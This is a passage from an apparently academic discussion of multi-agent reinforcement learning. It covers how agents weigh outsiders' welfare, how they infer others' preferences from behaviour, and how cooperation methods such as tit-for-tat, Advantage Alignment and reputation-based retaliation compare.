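The result also depends on whose welfare the average includes, because averaging over many people can make serious harm to one of them look negligible. Suppose four workers are in the warehouse and only one needs the aisle. Blocking it lowers the workers' mean reward by only 1.5 points, so λ must now exceed four thirds. If the objective uses the sum of the workers' rewards instead, the threshold stays at one third.

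A weight large enough to protect bystanders can also make the robots exploitable. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 point and the defector gains 4, so an agent with λ above one quarter will cooperate. Any weight that keeps the aisle clear for the worker would therefore also lead the robots to cooperate with a defector. The formula compares only losses and gains, regardless of whether the other party needs protection or is taking advantage.

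One solution is to weight different parties differently, which *Be Considerate* allows. Agents could give less weight to someone who repeatedly exploits them, but keep a minimum weight for everyone so that they never cause serious harm to save themselves a little effort. But designers could also use separate weights to favour teammates.

### Estimating what outsiders want

An agent has to estimate an outsider's welfare before it can take it into account. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent assume that others value the same kinds of things it does, much as Morri and colleagues' agent puts itself in its partner's place. This works between similar agents, but a robot rewarded for moving pallets might conclude that a resting worker would be better off moving pallets too.

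An agent could also try to infer what people want from their behaviour, but the same action can have different motives. A cook who leaves the stove to a colleague may dislike cooking or may be letting the colleague have the easier job. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching a single group generally isn't enough to work out what its members want, even when the observer knows how altruistic they are. Watching the same people in different groups can resolve most of the ambiguity, provided they behave differently enough in each. Adding one person to the original group is enough to form three groups in which everyone appears at least twice.

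In these experiments, methods that didn't separate people's own preferences from their attitudes to others sometimes produced agents that acted against the partners they were meant to cooperate with. For example, if someone harms a colleague out of spite, an agent might wrongly conclude that the colleague's losses are valuable and try to cause more of them.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the people being observed know each other's preferences, so their method suits long-standing colleagues better than strangers who meet once. With strangers, preserving people's options may be more practical than guessing their goals. Robots that keep every aisle passable don't need to know where the worker is going, although they will sometimes keep aisles open that nobody wants to use.

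### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in how well they protect the agents, what outsiders get from them, and how much the agents need to know about their partners:

| Method | Losses to an uncooperative outsider | Effect on other outsiders | What the agent must recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat | limited | cooperation pays, but misjudged partners suffer | the partner's moves and rewards |
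| Morri and colleagues' switching agent | limited in simple games | cooperation pays, but punishment is deliberately harmful | the partner's moves |
| Advantage Alignment | small | cooperators do fairly well, but the most trusting lose some reward | how the partner has behaved |
| Baker's uncertain relationships | reduced by retaliation | partners benefit, while others may be shut out | who did what, if there are several partners |
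| Mixed social value orientations | depends on the game | ranges from cooperation to exploitation | how the partner behaves |
| Outsiders' welfare in the objective | potentially large | protects passive bystanders if the weight is high enough | who is affected and what they want |

The conditional methods all respond to a partner's conduct and don't require advance information about whether it belongs to the team, so an outsider that cooperates can be treated as well as a teammate. But the conduct must be matched to the right individual. This is easy with two players, which is why Morri and colleagues limited their method to two. In Baker's three-player reputation test, each agent had a visible identity that lasted for the whole game. An outsider that could change its identity would escape punishment, and one that resembled a known defector might be punished for something it hadn't done.

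Larger groups create another problem, because many forms of retaliation can't be aimed at one individual. If an agent in Clean Up stops cleaning the river to punish a free rider, fewer apples grow for everyone, including the players who were helping.
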